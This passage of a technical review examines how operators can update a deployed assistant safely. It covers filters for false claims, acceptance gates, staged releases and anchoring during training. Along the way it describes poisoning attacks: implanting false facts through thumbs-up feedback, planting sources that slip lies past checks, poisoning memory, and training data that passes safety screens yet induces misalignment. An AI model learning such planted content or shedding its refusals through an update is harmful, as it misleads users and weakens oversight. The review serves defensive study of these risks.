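| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate correction, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Legitimate correction, no source | 4% | 1% |

The judges rejected 60–70% of the corrections that a source supported, even though their instructions said that any source they received was correct. In the university's case, a judge might reject "five working days" even when given the new regulations, if it had learned "three" in training.

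Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the same weakness in models used to grade answers. They gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. In some cases they replaced the reference with an answer that contradicted the model's knowledge. On science questions, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. Firmer instructions helped only partly, and asking the model to reason step by step made the drop larger.

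Many of those replacements were absurd, which probably exaggerated the problem. With plausible replacements on the same questions, GPT-4o lost 22 points. The problem was also smaller for facts that change quickly, so it may be smaller for deadlines too. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset. A newer judge might therefore accept many of the corrections that phi4 and Llama 3.2 rejected, though Metales and Grabenheinrich did not test one. But no judge can verify a new local rule without something to check it against.

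### Why the regression suite missed the lies

After each chunk, the regression test compared how strongly the candidate and the original model preferred the true answer on up to 200 unrelated facts. If the candidate's preference was weaker by more than a set limit, the program restored the previous adapter. Metales and Grabenheinrich set the limit from runs without lies, so that ordinary learning would usually pass.

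The test was built as the main safety check, but it slowed learning and barely changed the share of lies among the claims learned. With a simulated judge that was right 70% of the time, the test undid about 38 chunks per run. Lies made up 14.7% of the learned claims with the test and 15.3% without it. The test also reduced the share of new facts that the model learned from 67% to 40%.

A false birthplace for one person barely affects a model's answers about anything else, so the test suite had little to detect. When an update did fail the test, the rollback discarded the true claims in the chunk along with the false ones, because a statistical test of a whole update cannot identify the claim responsible.

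Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found much the same with a broad benchmark. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones, using the same amount of text. On 14,042 exam-style questions, the copy trained on false statements scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model, but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on true ones. That last difference could easily be chance, so the benchmark scores showed damage from training but not whether the training statements were true.

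If the university's assistant learned "ten working days" as the certificate deadline, its answers about library fines might not change, so the claim would pass a test suite made up of such questions. Adding the certificate deadline to the suite helps only if somebody has already looked up the new rule. If the suite still lists three days as the right answer, it will reject both the true update and the false one. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest that questions closely related to each claim might work better, but did not test this.

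### Trusted sources, and planted ones

The last filter rechecks claims that the previous filter held back. If a trusted source states the same value, the model learns the claim without consulting the judge. The regulations page gives the deadline as five working days, so the model learns the correct deadline. The false deadline of ten days stays on hold because no page gives that figure.

The table shows results for the smallest Qwen model when sources existed for half the claims. The simulated judge was right 90% of the time.

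| Judge | Filters after surprise | Corrections learned | New facts learned | Known-fact lies believed | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Simulated | Judge and prior | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Simulated | Judge, prior and source | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |
| phi4 | Judge | 19% | 55% | 9% | 23 |
| phi4 | Judge and prior | 7% | 40% | 6% | 16 |
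| phi4 | Judge, prior and source | 47% | 54% | 7% | 9 |

No lie passed the source check in these runs, but only because the experiment did not allow a lie to have a matching source. When Metales and Grabenheinrich gave 30% of the known-fact lies a planted source, the model treated 29% of such lies as true, instead of 8%. The complete system then learned 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 for the judge alone, because the source check let lies bypass the judge.

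Honest sources can also be out of date. When 30% of the sourced corrections came with a source that still gave the old value, the share of corrections the model learned fell from 63% to 48%. If the examinations office announces the new deadline by email but doesn't update its page for a fortnight, the filter will hold back the correct deadline until then.

Counting sources is not enough, because ten copies of one false notice add no evidence. Metales and Grabenheinrich propose keeping a new claim in a memory that staff can erase, and training the model on it only after several independent sources confirm it. They have not tested this proposal.

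Software for stored text can apply a similar rule without training anything. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes Veracium, a memory library that lets an assistant mention a claim supported only by third-party text, but only as unverified. A note that combines several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one, so summarising a doubtful document does not make it more credible. If a student pasted a forwarded message about a ten-day limit, the assistant could report that the message existed but could not give ten days as the rule.

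Records of where a claim came from, and when, have limits of their own. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, studied notes about users' preferences and proved that any rule using only the time since the old preference was last confirmed and the channel of the new one must satisfy

a + r ≥ 1 − δ

against the most capable attacker allowed. Here a is the share of planted claims that the rule accepts, r is the share of genuine changes that it rejects, and δ measures how different the two kinds of claim look on those two features, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). If δ is 0.1 and the rule accepts only 10% of planted claims, it must reject at least 80% of genuine changes.

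Asking the user can overcome this limit because it brings in new information. The CAPTURE system also uses the full conversation history and can quarantine a claim until something confirms it. In simulated conversations, it followed 83.5% of genuine changes, while 11.5% of poisoning attempts succeeded. A memory that favoured recent notes followed 85.7% of genuine changes, but 51.6% of poisoning attempts against it succeeded. When an attacker had CAPTURE's weights and adapted to it, the attacker's success rate against CAPTURE rose to 24.7%.

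The assistant should ask a student whether she now wants shorter answers, but her confirmation isn't evidence about a deadline, which the assistant would have to check with the examinations office.

### False facts through ordinary feedback

These filters check explicit claims, but a model can also learn false facts from ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with no special access could implant a false fact through chat and thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, if the developer later trained on it. In the simulation, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, malicious feedback made up a tenth of the training examples. In multiple-choice questions about invented entities, the rate at which the model chose the false claim rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%. Its score on a general benchmark hardly changed, so a broad regression suite would probably have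 missed the problem.

The effect was much weaker in open-ended answers. With the same amount of feedback, the model went back to its original answers about the invented entities. Even with a much larger amount of malicious feedback, it gave the false claim only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits transferred better, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

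This is firmer evidence than Tay's worst tweets, which may have only repeated what users wrote. It also shows that the filters can't assess a thumbs-up, because it contains no statement to judge. To apply them to ratings, an operator would have to extract the factual claims from each approved answer and check those before training. In a test with false financial news, the attack still largely worked on multiple-choice questions when genuine feedback outnumbered malicious feedback by 100 to 1.

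In research at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026). Looking for harmful content is therefore not a complete defence either.

### Keeping facts in documents instead

The university could avoid much of this by having the assistant retrieve the regulations page instead of storing the deadline in its weights. Staff could then correct a wrong page and see who had changed it and when.

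Errors trained into a model's weights are harder to remove. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a fixed program picked a country's capital from a model's yes-or-no answers. After the model was trained on false capitals, further training on the true ones restored its direct answers but not the choices that depended on them. An assistant retrained to correct a false deadline of "ten working days" might state the right deadline but still tell a student on day eight that she was in time.

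An assistant that uses retrieval still has to judge which sources to trust, because a false page can mislead it just as a false lesson can. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gave models passages and told them to answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. When told to use only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its knowledge. An assistant trained on the three-day rule could therefore read the new page and still answer "three".

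Metales and Grabenheinrich recommend retrieval for facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed. They would update weights only for stable facts in constant use, or for systems that cannot retrieve documents. They did not run a retrieval system on the same stream, so their experiment cannot show how many lies it would have repeated. An exam deadline belongs in a document, provided the university controls who can edit it.

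## Tests of acceptance checks on finished updates

An update that contains only true facts can still change an assistant's answers to questions the update was not meant to affect, and filtering incoming claims cannot detect this. An operator therefore also has to test the updated assistant before deciding whether it should replace the current version.

### Releasing an update in stages

Suppose the university has trained a candidate that gives undergraduates five working days to submit a certificate. Staff first freeze it by saving an exact copy and making no further changes. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains that a released model's benchmark report, adversarial tests, integration tests and any outside sign-off all apply to one exact set of weights. If staff fix even a small mistake during testing, they have a new candidate and should restart the tests. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a similar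 rule for agents that revise themselves. The system keeps one official version and one release candidate at a time, and either promotes or discards the candidate.

Staff then run the regression suite on the candidate. They compare its answers with the incumbent's question by question and count corrections and negative flips separately, as AgentDevel does.

The next check is a shadow run, in which the current and updated versions both answer live questions but students see only the current version's replies. This covers questions that nobody thought to put in the test suite. It is less useful for long conversations, because a student's second message responds to what the current version said.

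If the results are good, staff give the candidate to a small share of students. If it answers 1% of 100,000 questions a day, a fault in one answer per 1,000 would affect about one answer a day instead of 100. This limits the harm, but staff could easily miss the fault. After this limited release, they either give the candidate to everyone or roll it back.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support agent that the company updates in much this way. New prompts and search settings must pass offline regression checks and a staged rollout, and the agent can return to the previous version if a safeguard fails. LinkedIn tries new patterns in new workflows with little traffic before extending them to busy ones. A full cycle takes hours to days.

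Rolling back an update does not undo the harm it has already caused. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, note that restoring a robot's software does not repair an object it has damaged. Likewise, a rollback does not help a student who has already missed a deadline because of the candidate version's answer. To find affected students, staff need a log of which version answered each question.

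### What to save when the update is text

If the update is a memory, a prompt or a skill, staff need to record the model version, the search settings and the tools as well as the text to be able to restore the old behaviour, because the same prompt can have different effects on two models. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a rollback must restore search indexes, links to other software and any presets derived from the old text. If the university restored an earlier regulations page but not the search index, the assistant could keep retrieving the withdrawn page.

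Memory is harder to restore because the assistant keeps writing to it during the trial. Returning the whole store to an earlier version would also delete useful notes written since, so it is better to track each note separately. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes updates that move from candidate to active, and later to revised, quarantined or retired. It also compares Google's Gemini CLI, which waits for approval before applying memories or skills it extracted automatically, with Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes project memory that users can inspect and edit.

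The tests need versions too. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) attaches to each skill a regression suite built from the skill's past successes and failures. The checks cover the result, the steps the agent took and things that must not happen. Each check has a severity label, and after testing the system commits the edit, attempts a limited repair or rolls back. The system refreshes the suite as people's use of the skill changes, so passes in March and June may refer to different tests.

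*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) notes that two comparable self-improving robot systems were described without mention of version histories, a gate based on held-out tests or a way to roll back updates.

### Counting wins and losses separately

The simplest check accepts an update if the average test score rises. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, identify two faults in this rule. An update can raise the average while making some previously correct answers wrong. And if an operator tries many updates on a small test set, the best score is probably inflated by chance.

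*HarnessEvolve* (2026) deals with part of this by requiring a minimum gain on the current batch of tasks and limiting the loss on each of several recent batches. But it still compares batch averages, and older batches drop out of the comparison.

SAGE compares the incumbent and the candidate on the same questions and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. Let w be the number of wins (wrong answers corrected) and ℓ the number of losses (right answers broken). The operator chooses a weight λ of at least 1, which sets how many wins it takes to make up for one loss. SAGE accepts the candidate only if all three conditions hold:

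- The weighted gain, w − λℓ, is above zero.
- The result is unlikely to be luck. If each of the w + ℓ changes had a λ/(1 + λ) chance of being a win, the probability of at least w wins must be below a threshold such as 5%.
- The losses make up no more than a set share of the questions the incumbent got right.

When λ = 1, the luck test treats each change as a coin toss. Eight wins and no losses would happen by chance 0.4% of the time, so SAGE accepts the candidate if its losses are within the limit. A candidate with twenty wins and twelve losses has the same net gain of eight, and the simple gate would accept both. SAGE keeps the incumbent in the second case because chance would produce a result at least that good 10.8% of the time.

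Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on agents that improve by editing a skill document. An existing system, SkillOpt, generated the edits, and either SkillOpt's own simple gate or SAGE selected which to keep. The tests covered four models and five benchmarks, and the table averages the results over the models. A regression here is a question that the agent solved with the current skill but failed after an accepted edit.

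| Benchmark | Regressions, simple gate | Regressions, SAGE | Final score, simple gate | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 34.8% | 0% | 36.9 | 52.3 |
| OfficeQA (questions on business documents) | 41.5% | 0% | 39.4 | 52.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 17.4% | 0% | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 77.2 | 83.2 |
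| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.9% | 2.9% | 67.7 | 74.5 |

SAGE raised scores most on the two benchmarks where the simple gate had the highest regression rates. With DeepSeek-V4, for example, the simple gate's regression rate on LiveMath was 36.5%, and SAGE raised the final score from 34.15 to 48.78. Wang and colleagues conclude that a gate helps most where there are many harmful edits to block and does little elsewhere.

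Their figures only partly fit that explanation. On SpreadsheetBench, edits accepted by the simple gate broke 17.4% of solved tasks, yet SAGE added only 2.6 points. On ALFWorld, such edits broke far fewer solved tasks, but SAGE added 6.8 points on average and 11.5 with one model. Some of SAGE's benefit may come from rejecting edits that did well in testing by chance but didn't help afterwards.

Wang and colleagues give no score for the original, unedited skill, so it is unclear how much the agents learned under SAGE and how much they only avoided damage. They also give no margins of error for the final scores. Because SAGE reuses the same questions for every decision, its 5% threshold applies to each comparison, not to the whole series.

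### A budget for each edit

A gate can also shrink an update instead of rejecting it. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, taught Qwen2.5-7B from eight passages in turn, training a LoRA adapter on each. Before merging an adapter into the model, they measured its effect against a budget. If the effect exceeded the budget, they searched for the largest fraction of the adapter, down to a tenth, that stayed within it, and rejected the adapter if they found none.

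Hoy and Celik tested limits on lost accuracy on questions about earlier passages, on lost confidence, and on KL divergence. The accuracy limit worked best. When each edit could lower accuracy by at most seven percentage points, average accuracy over the eight passages ended five points above the original model's, and the acceptance check rejected no edits. They report this as a 40% improvement, which is the sum of the eight gains. With a KL limit of about 0.49 nats per token, the average gain was 1.9 points. With a tighter limit of 0.35 nats, the check rejected 17 of 84 edits and the model finished 2.5 points below the original.

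Most settings left the model at a similar overall distance from the original, so this distance was a poor guide to how much the model had learned and kept. Limiting each edit also did not limit the total divergence, which was about 1.08 nats after eight edits under the 0.49-nat budget.

These differences are uncertain, because each setting had only 12 runs and the standard error for a single passage was usually between 5 and 10 points. Hoy and Celik also did not run the same edits without a gate, so their experiment compares budgets but cannot show that any budget reduced forgetting.

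### Which tests predicted hidden results

The quality of the tests can matter more than the rule that combines them. Cheng and colleagues studied an agent that repairs small programs and saves what it learns as a short instruction. Their acceptance check used public examples, private tests that the agent never saw, and metamorphic tests. They compared its results with those of hidden tests for 479 proposed instructions.

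The public examples ranked a useful proposal above a useless or harmful one 75.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The private and metamorphic tests together did so 99.8% of the time. The public examples approved 209 proposals that did not help, 197 of them harmful, while the private and metamorphic tests approved 12, three of them harmful. The two sets of errors overlapped little, but combining the tests did not improve any decision.

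The public examples were weak by design, since the broken programs already passed them. An operator can easily write equally weak tests by accident. If the university's suite covered only postgraduates' deadlines, the incumbent would pass without having learned the new rule, and so would a candidate that had failed to learn it.

Even accurate tests can miss harm to tasks they don't include. In eight runs, the gate accepted an instruction for repairing boundary errors, such as whether a range includes its endpoints. All eight instructions passed hidden tests on boundary tasks. When the agent used them for every task, six of the eight lowered its overall score, because they made it worse at kinds of repair that the gate had not yet tested. None lowered the score when the agent used them only for boundary tasks.

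Cheng and colleagues then ran 27 more sequences, varying the order of the task types and the strictness of the gates. The scores are averages on hidden tests, where 1 is perfect.

| Gate | Score, instruction used for every task | Harmful updates accepted | Score, instruction used only for its own kind of task | Harmful updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.793 | None | 0.793 | None |
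| Accept nearly everything | 0.696 | 168 of 324 | 0.871 | 24 of 321 |
| Average of public examples | 0.744 | 71 of 151 | 0.884 | 11 of 287 |
| Every test must pass | 0.785 | 6 of 12 | 0.848 | 0 of 63 |

Every gate did better than leaving the agent alone when each instruction applied only in some situations, but none did when instructions applied everywhere. In the limited case, the strictest gate accepted no harmful updates but reduced how much the agent learned. That tradeoff may suit a rule about disclosing marks, but probably not a preference about layout.

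The limit depends on recognising each task's type. The agent had correct type labels in these runs. When a program had to guess them, the strict gate's score fell from 0.848 to 0.810. The method made almost no difference with a stronger model that scored 0.909 without updates.

### When a gate rejects noise or blocks learning

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, found that chance mostly determined which updates passed their acceptance check. Their agent handles simulated customer-service requests and revises its memory after failures. To be accepted, an update had to fix the failure that prompted it and then pass a regression check on 10 to 14 other tasks.

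On so few tasks, scores from two runs of an unchanged system could differ by about 12 percentage points. Of 18 updates that the gate rejected, 17 had scores within the range expected from chance alone. Three of the rejected updates later showed clear gains on a larger set of 86 tasks.

In another run, Yu and colleagues kept the repair requirement but recorded the result of the regression check without enforcing it. The check would have blocked two of the three updates, for apparent losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points. On the 86 tasks, all three resulting versions scored 14.5 to 18.0 points above the original.

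Three updates are too few to show that the regression check was unnecessary. In one gated run, success rose from 54.1% to 71.5% over two updates and later fell to 63.4%, so later updates can reverse some of the earlier gains. The three-update experiment is better evidence that its test set was too small. A stricter statistical rule would not have helped, because on 12 questions SAGE's test at the 5% level requires at least five wins even with no losses, an improvement of 42 percentage points.

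In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) show how a valid gate can block learning altogether. They simulated a robot that learns to push ten kinds of object, one after another. Each update had to improve the new task without lowering success on earlier ones by more than five points, and the gate could use 2,000 trials to check this.

A conservative gate admitted none of 256 updates, even with a limit of 20,000 trials. It relied on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that allows for the widest possible variation between trials. In one typical case, it needed 4,229 paired trials per task to rule out a five-point loss, even if the old and new versions behaved identically in every trial. A gate that counted wins and losses, much as SAGE does, needed 117. It admitted 81 of the 256 updates with a limit of 2,000 trials and 229 with a limit of 20,000. None of the admitted updates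 broke the conditions.

When each decision affected what the robot learned next, the conservative gate left final success at 31.4%, the same as never updating. The gate that counted wins and losses reached 59.6%. Adopting every update reached 100% when training mixed in examples from earlier tasks, but only 28.1% with plain fine-tuning, which was worse than never updating. A good training method therefore raised success more than either gate did, but an operator who is unsure of the training method still needs a check. The simulation was very simple, and mixing in earlier examples might work less well on a real robot.

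Ma and Wu recommend reporting how often a gate adopts no update in rounds where at least one acceptable update was available. Without this figure, a gate that blocks everything looks perfectly safe. The gate that counted wins and losses adopted nothing in 60.4% of these rounds.

They also point out a weakness in comparing every candidate with the original version. Suppose success on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The last version is still within five points of the original, even though it has lost everything learned since. Their gate therefore replaces the reference with a newer version whenever it can show that the newer version is at least as good.

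### Certificates, slices and standing conditions

Rival schemes are designed to give operators a firmer guarantee. Balachandran's system, DISCERN, checks only the disagreements in live traffic and issues either a certificate or an alarm.

In tests on 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates were certified without anyone looking up a correct answer. When answers were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for a random sample of all traffic. The language models in these tests had at most 1.4 billion parameters and did classification tasks. Balachandran explicitly excludes chat quality and open-ended text that a judge has to score.

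An update can be certified overall and still harm a small group. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) therefore sets a tolerance for each of several predefined groups of inputs, called slices. If the evidence for any slice is insufficient, the operator keeps the current model unchanged.

The slice-wise rule differs from a rule that releases a candidate unless a test proves harm. Suppose the suite has 20 questions from postgraduates, and the candidate breaks three answers and corrects none. If losses and gains were equally likely, all three changes would be losses 12.5% of the time, so the harm is not statistically significant, even though the observed loss is 15 percentage points. The other rule would release this candidate, while the slice-wise rule would keep the current version. The slice-wise rule also ends the update attempt after a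 failure, because testing candidate after candidate on the same slices would eventually let one through by luck. Its guarantee covers only the slices defined beforehand.

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes conditions that must hold at every release, whatever the update is for. There are six of these standing invariants:

- Every action passes through one control point, which issues a single-use permit.
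- The system may tighten its own rules, but only a person may loosen them.
- The system logs every decision, including those made by people.
- The control point works from digital fingerprints of content, so it need not hold sensitive text.
- Optional features cost nothing until someone uses them.
- Developers write the acceptance test before the feature.

Soni checked the core safety conditions by having a program explore all 291 states of a simplified model of the control system. It found no way for an action to bypass the control point. To check that the program could detect faults, Soni also gave it deliberately broken versions, and it caught them. The conditions stayed the same through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563.

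This could work well for a university assistant that looks up records, because a standing condition could stop it from opening another student's marks, whatever an update had taught it. But the proof covers the logic that controls actions, not the text a model writes, so it would not catch a wrong deadline. Soni designed and graded all the tests, as the paper acknowledges. The rule about tightening also protects against only one kind of drift, since a system that can become stricter without approval but needs a person to relax it may gradually become less useful.

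### Refusals and tone

None of these experiments measured whether updates changed an assistant's refusals or conversational tone. A gate that works well on ordinary questions can miss that an update has removed every refusal. Suppose the incumbent gets 1,000 questions in the suite right, including 20 where it refuses to disclose another student's marks. The candidate discloses the marks in all 20 cases but corrects 40 answers that the incumbent got wrong. With λ = 1 and a 2% limit on losses, the candidate passes all three of SAGE's conditions.

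*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends comparing behaviour on a fixed set of prompts before an update takes effect. If the updated assistant keeps its task scores but refuses less reliably, skips a required confirmation or gains wider use of tools, the operator should narrow the update, quarantine it or send it for review. The operator should run the same prompts again after later updates.

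Refusals suit this kind of test because staff can usually judge them right or wrong. The university could treat requests for other people's marks as a separate slice. To show with 95% confidence that the candidate has lost fewer than 1% of these refusals, it would need to test about 299 varied requests and find that none had been lost. It would also need similar-looking but harmless requests, such as a student asking how the university calculates her own mark, to prevent a candidate from passing by refusing everything.

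Tone is much harder to test, because there is seldom one correct reply and replies vary even without an update. Staff could compare pairs of replies without knowing which version produced them, and include pairs from two runs of the current version to measure ordinary variation. They would have to look for particular faults, such as agreeing with a student's false claim, instead of choosing the reply they prefer. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval of flattering replies than to testers' unease.

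## Tests of training methods that limit unwanted change

A gate can only accept or reject what training produces. In Ma and Wu's robot simulation, mixing examples from earlier tasks into training raised final success more than either gate did. If a training method keeps updates narrow, a gate is less likely to reject a useful lesson because of its side effects.

### Replay, penalties and distillation

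The oldest method for reducing forgetting is replay, which mixes old training examples with new ones. The university would train its assistant on old questions about library fines and coursework alongside questions about the new deadline.

Another approach penalises changes to important weights. In elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, training minimises

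L_new + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and θᵢ is its new value. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old answers depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If F is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, changing the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as changing the second by 1.

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Li and Hoiem used it to reduce forgetting by training the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs, so they didn't need the old training data. Positive-congruent training, from 2021, is designed specifically to reduce negative flips. One version, focal distillation, keeps the new model close to the old one mainly on training examples that the old model got right.

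### Anchoring to the incumbent's answers

Anchoring is also a form of distillation, and Usama and Qadir do not present the formula as new. They tested whether it could keep an update inside its declared scope. Training minimises

L = L_task + β · KL(incumbent, candidate),

where L_task is the error on the new lesson and the KL divergence is an average over ordinary prompts. At each step, the program takes a batch of training examples and a batch of these anchor prompts. It runs the anchor prompts through both versions and compares their probabilities at the point where the model gives its answer. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the target is whatever the incumbent would have said. The university could use last month's questions.

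The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises changes to other answers. Suppose a change to the weights would raise the probability of the new deadline from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers L_task by ln(0.95/0.5), or 0.64. Suppose it would also shift the answers to the anchor prompts by an average of 0.226 nats, as when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6. With β = 1, the total loss falls by about 0.42, so training pushes the weights towards this change. With β = 10, the penalty of 2.26 outweighs the 0.64 gain, so training pushes them towards some other way of learning the deadline.

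The table compares leakage with and without anchoring. Where it gives two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Update | Qwen, plain | Qwen, anchored | Llama, plain | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, adapter | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal, adapter | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News rule, adapter | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |
| News rule with shuffled options, adapter | 7.9% | 1.8% | 11.4% | 2.8% |
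| Medical, reinforcement learning | 5.0%, 7.4% | 2.2%, 2.3% | 13.8%, 10.9% | 4.3%, 3.8% |
| News rule, reinforcement learning | 19.7%, 8.6% | 1.5%, 1.2% | 27.3%, 19.2% | 2.0%, 2.0% |

Raising β from 1 to 10 lowered the medical adapter's leakage further, to 1.4% on Qwen and 2.5% on Llama. Anchoring cut leakage three- to sevenfold for the medical, legal and shuffled news adapters. The larger fall for the original news rule is partly misleading, because anchoring also stopped the models from learning to prefer option C everywhere, though they still learned to refile the news articles.

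Usama and Qadir then retrained the medical, legal and news adapters with new random seeds and tested them on 11,951 questions they had set aside. All six combinations of update and model were certified as having at most 5% leakage. Anchoring also worked on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but much less well on Mistral-7B, where the medical update still leaked 10.9%.

### Choosing the anchor prompts

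The anchor prompts have to share the format of the questions the operator wants to protect. When Usama and Qadir used multiple-choice questions from other datasets, leakage was 1.8 to 6.7%, nearly as low as with prompts from their own pool. When they used general chat text, it was 8.4 to 30.0%, barely better than no anchoring.

The same was true of the maths training that had changed the substance of 36.3% of a small Qwen model's short factual answers. Multiple-choice anchors reduced this only to 29.4%, but adding free-form questions reduced it to 12.3%, about twice the numerical floor. The model's gain in maths was no smaller. A university that anchored only on multiple-choice questions could therefore leave its assistant's ordinary conversations largely unprotected.

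The subject of the prompts has a smaller effect. When Usama and Qadir left general-knowledge questions out of the anchors, the medical update leaked 10.1% on those questions in Llama with β = 1 and 5.5% with β = 10.

In open-ended chat, plain updates had changed the substance of 40 to 51% of replies. Anchored adapters changed 23 to 25% on Qwen and 28 to 36% on Llama. The Qwen figures are about what a tiny random change to the weights produces, and the Llama figures are at or somewhat above that level. Anchoring made no measurable difference to refusals, but the medical update had hardly changed those even without anchoring.

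The learning rate also has to be low enough for the penalty to work. With full fine-tuning at a rate of 10⁻⁵, anchored updates still leaked 12 to 20%, and the divergence on the anchor prompts never fell below about 0.12 nats, however large β was. At a tenth of that rate, with more anchor prompts per step, leakage fell to between 1.6 and 2.9%. An operator should therefore check that the divergence on the anchor prompts is small at the end of training, not just that the formula included a penalty.

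### What anchoring gives up

Anchoring reduced how much Qwen learned about medicine. On 6,277 medical questions, the plain adapter raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, while the anchored ones raised it by 1.5 to 2.2. The gap was similar on a separate medical exam. Anchoring did not reduce Llama's gain, but its plain adapter had raised accuracy by only about one point.

Anchoring also prevents useful side effects, such as the small rise in Qwen's accuracy outside medicine after the plain medical update. If the university's assistant gives the wrong library hours today, anchoring trains it to keep giving them. Mistakes that staff know about should therefore go into the declared scope, with the correct answers in the training data.

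Anchoring also failed to preserve Qwen's answers to questions closely related to the 400 false facts, and about nine in ten still changed. The editing method MEMIT changed only 3.9% of these answers, so it may suit isolated facts better.

### Replay, weight averaging and smaller learning rates

Usama and Qadir compared anchoring with the remedies that a developer would probably try first. These are their results for adapters on Qwen.

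| Method | Medical gain, in points | Medical leakage | Increase in articles refiled, in points | News-rule leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2.2 | 9.9% | 82.7 | 21.8% |
| Less training (lowest leakage of nine settings) | 0.6 | 4.2% | 81.5 | 12.1% |
| A quarter of the weight change | 2.5 | 4.8% | 35.8 | 4.4% |
| Half of the weight change | 3.2 | 7.0% | 79.9 | 8.1% |
| Penalty on the size of the weight change | 3.5 | 6.7% | 81.5 | 10.8% |
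| Replay of 1,000 prompts | 2.3 | 6.5% | 83.9 | 6.6% |
| Focal distillation | 2.1 | 5.3% | 80.3 | About 4.5% |
| Anchoring, β = 10 | 2.0 | 1.4% | 82.3 | 1.1% |

The reduced-training settings combined three learning rates with one, two or four passes through the data. Even the gentlest setting let the news rule leak far more than anchoring did, and it lost most of the gain from the medical update.

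Weight averaging takes a point between the incumbent's weights and the candidate's. For the medical update, applying a quarter of the weight change kept the whole gain and halved the leakage. But the same fraction lost more than half of the news rule. A rule that overturns confident answers probably needs a larger weight change before those answers change at all.

Replay did worse than anchoring, but the gap was smaller than the older methods' reputation might suggest. Like anchoring, it needed no labels, because it used the incumbent's own choices as the right answers. It may have done worse because it taught only the chosen letter, while anchoring also taught how close the decision had been. But replay used 1,000 prompts and anchoring drew about 4,000 over the course of training, which could also explain the gap.

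Focal distillation restrains the model on the prompts that teach the lesson. At ten times the strength, it stopped nearly all the leakage, but the share of articles refiled rose by only 2.4 points instead of about 80. The weight penalty treated every weight as equally important, so this comparison does not directly test elastic weight consolidation.

### Why learning from its own answers helps a model remember

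In on-policy training, a model learns from answers it generated itself instead of answers from another source. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, and it had fewer side effects in Usama and Qadir's matched runs and in the 15-dimension comparison of training methods. But those runs included a KL penalty, which might account for some of the difference.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) removed the penalty. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry and the use of software tools, then tested each on six unrelated benchmarks. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less than those given supervised training. In maths, even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

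Their explanation is that a task often has many correct solutions, and on-policy training finds one near the model's starting point. They tested this with a small network that had already learned a little about handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

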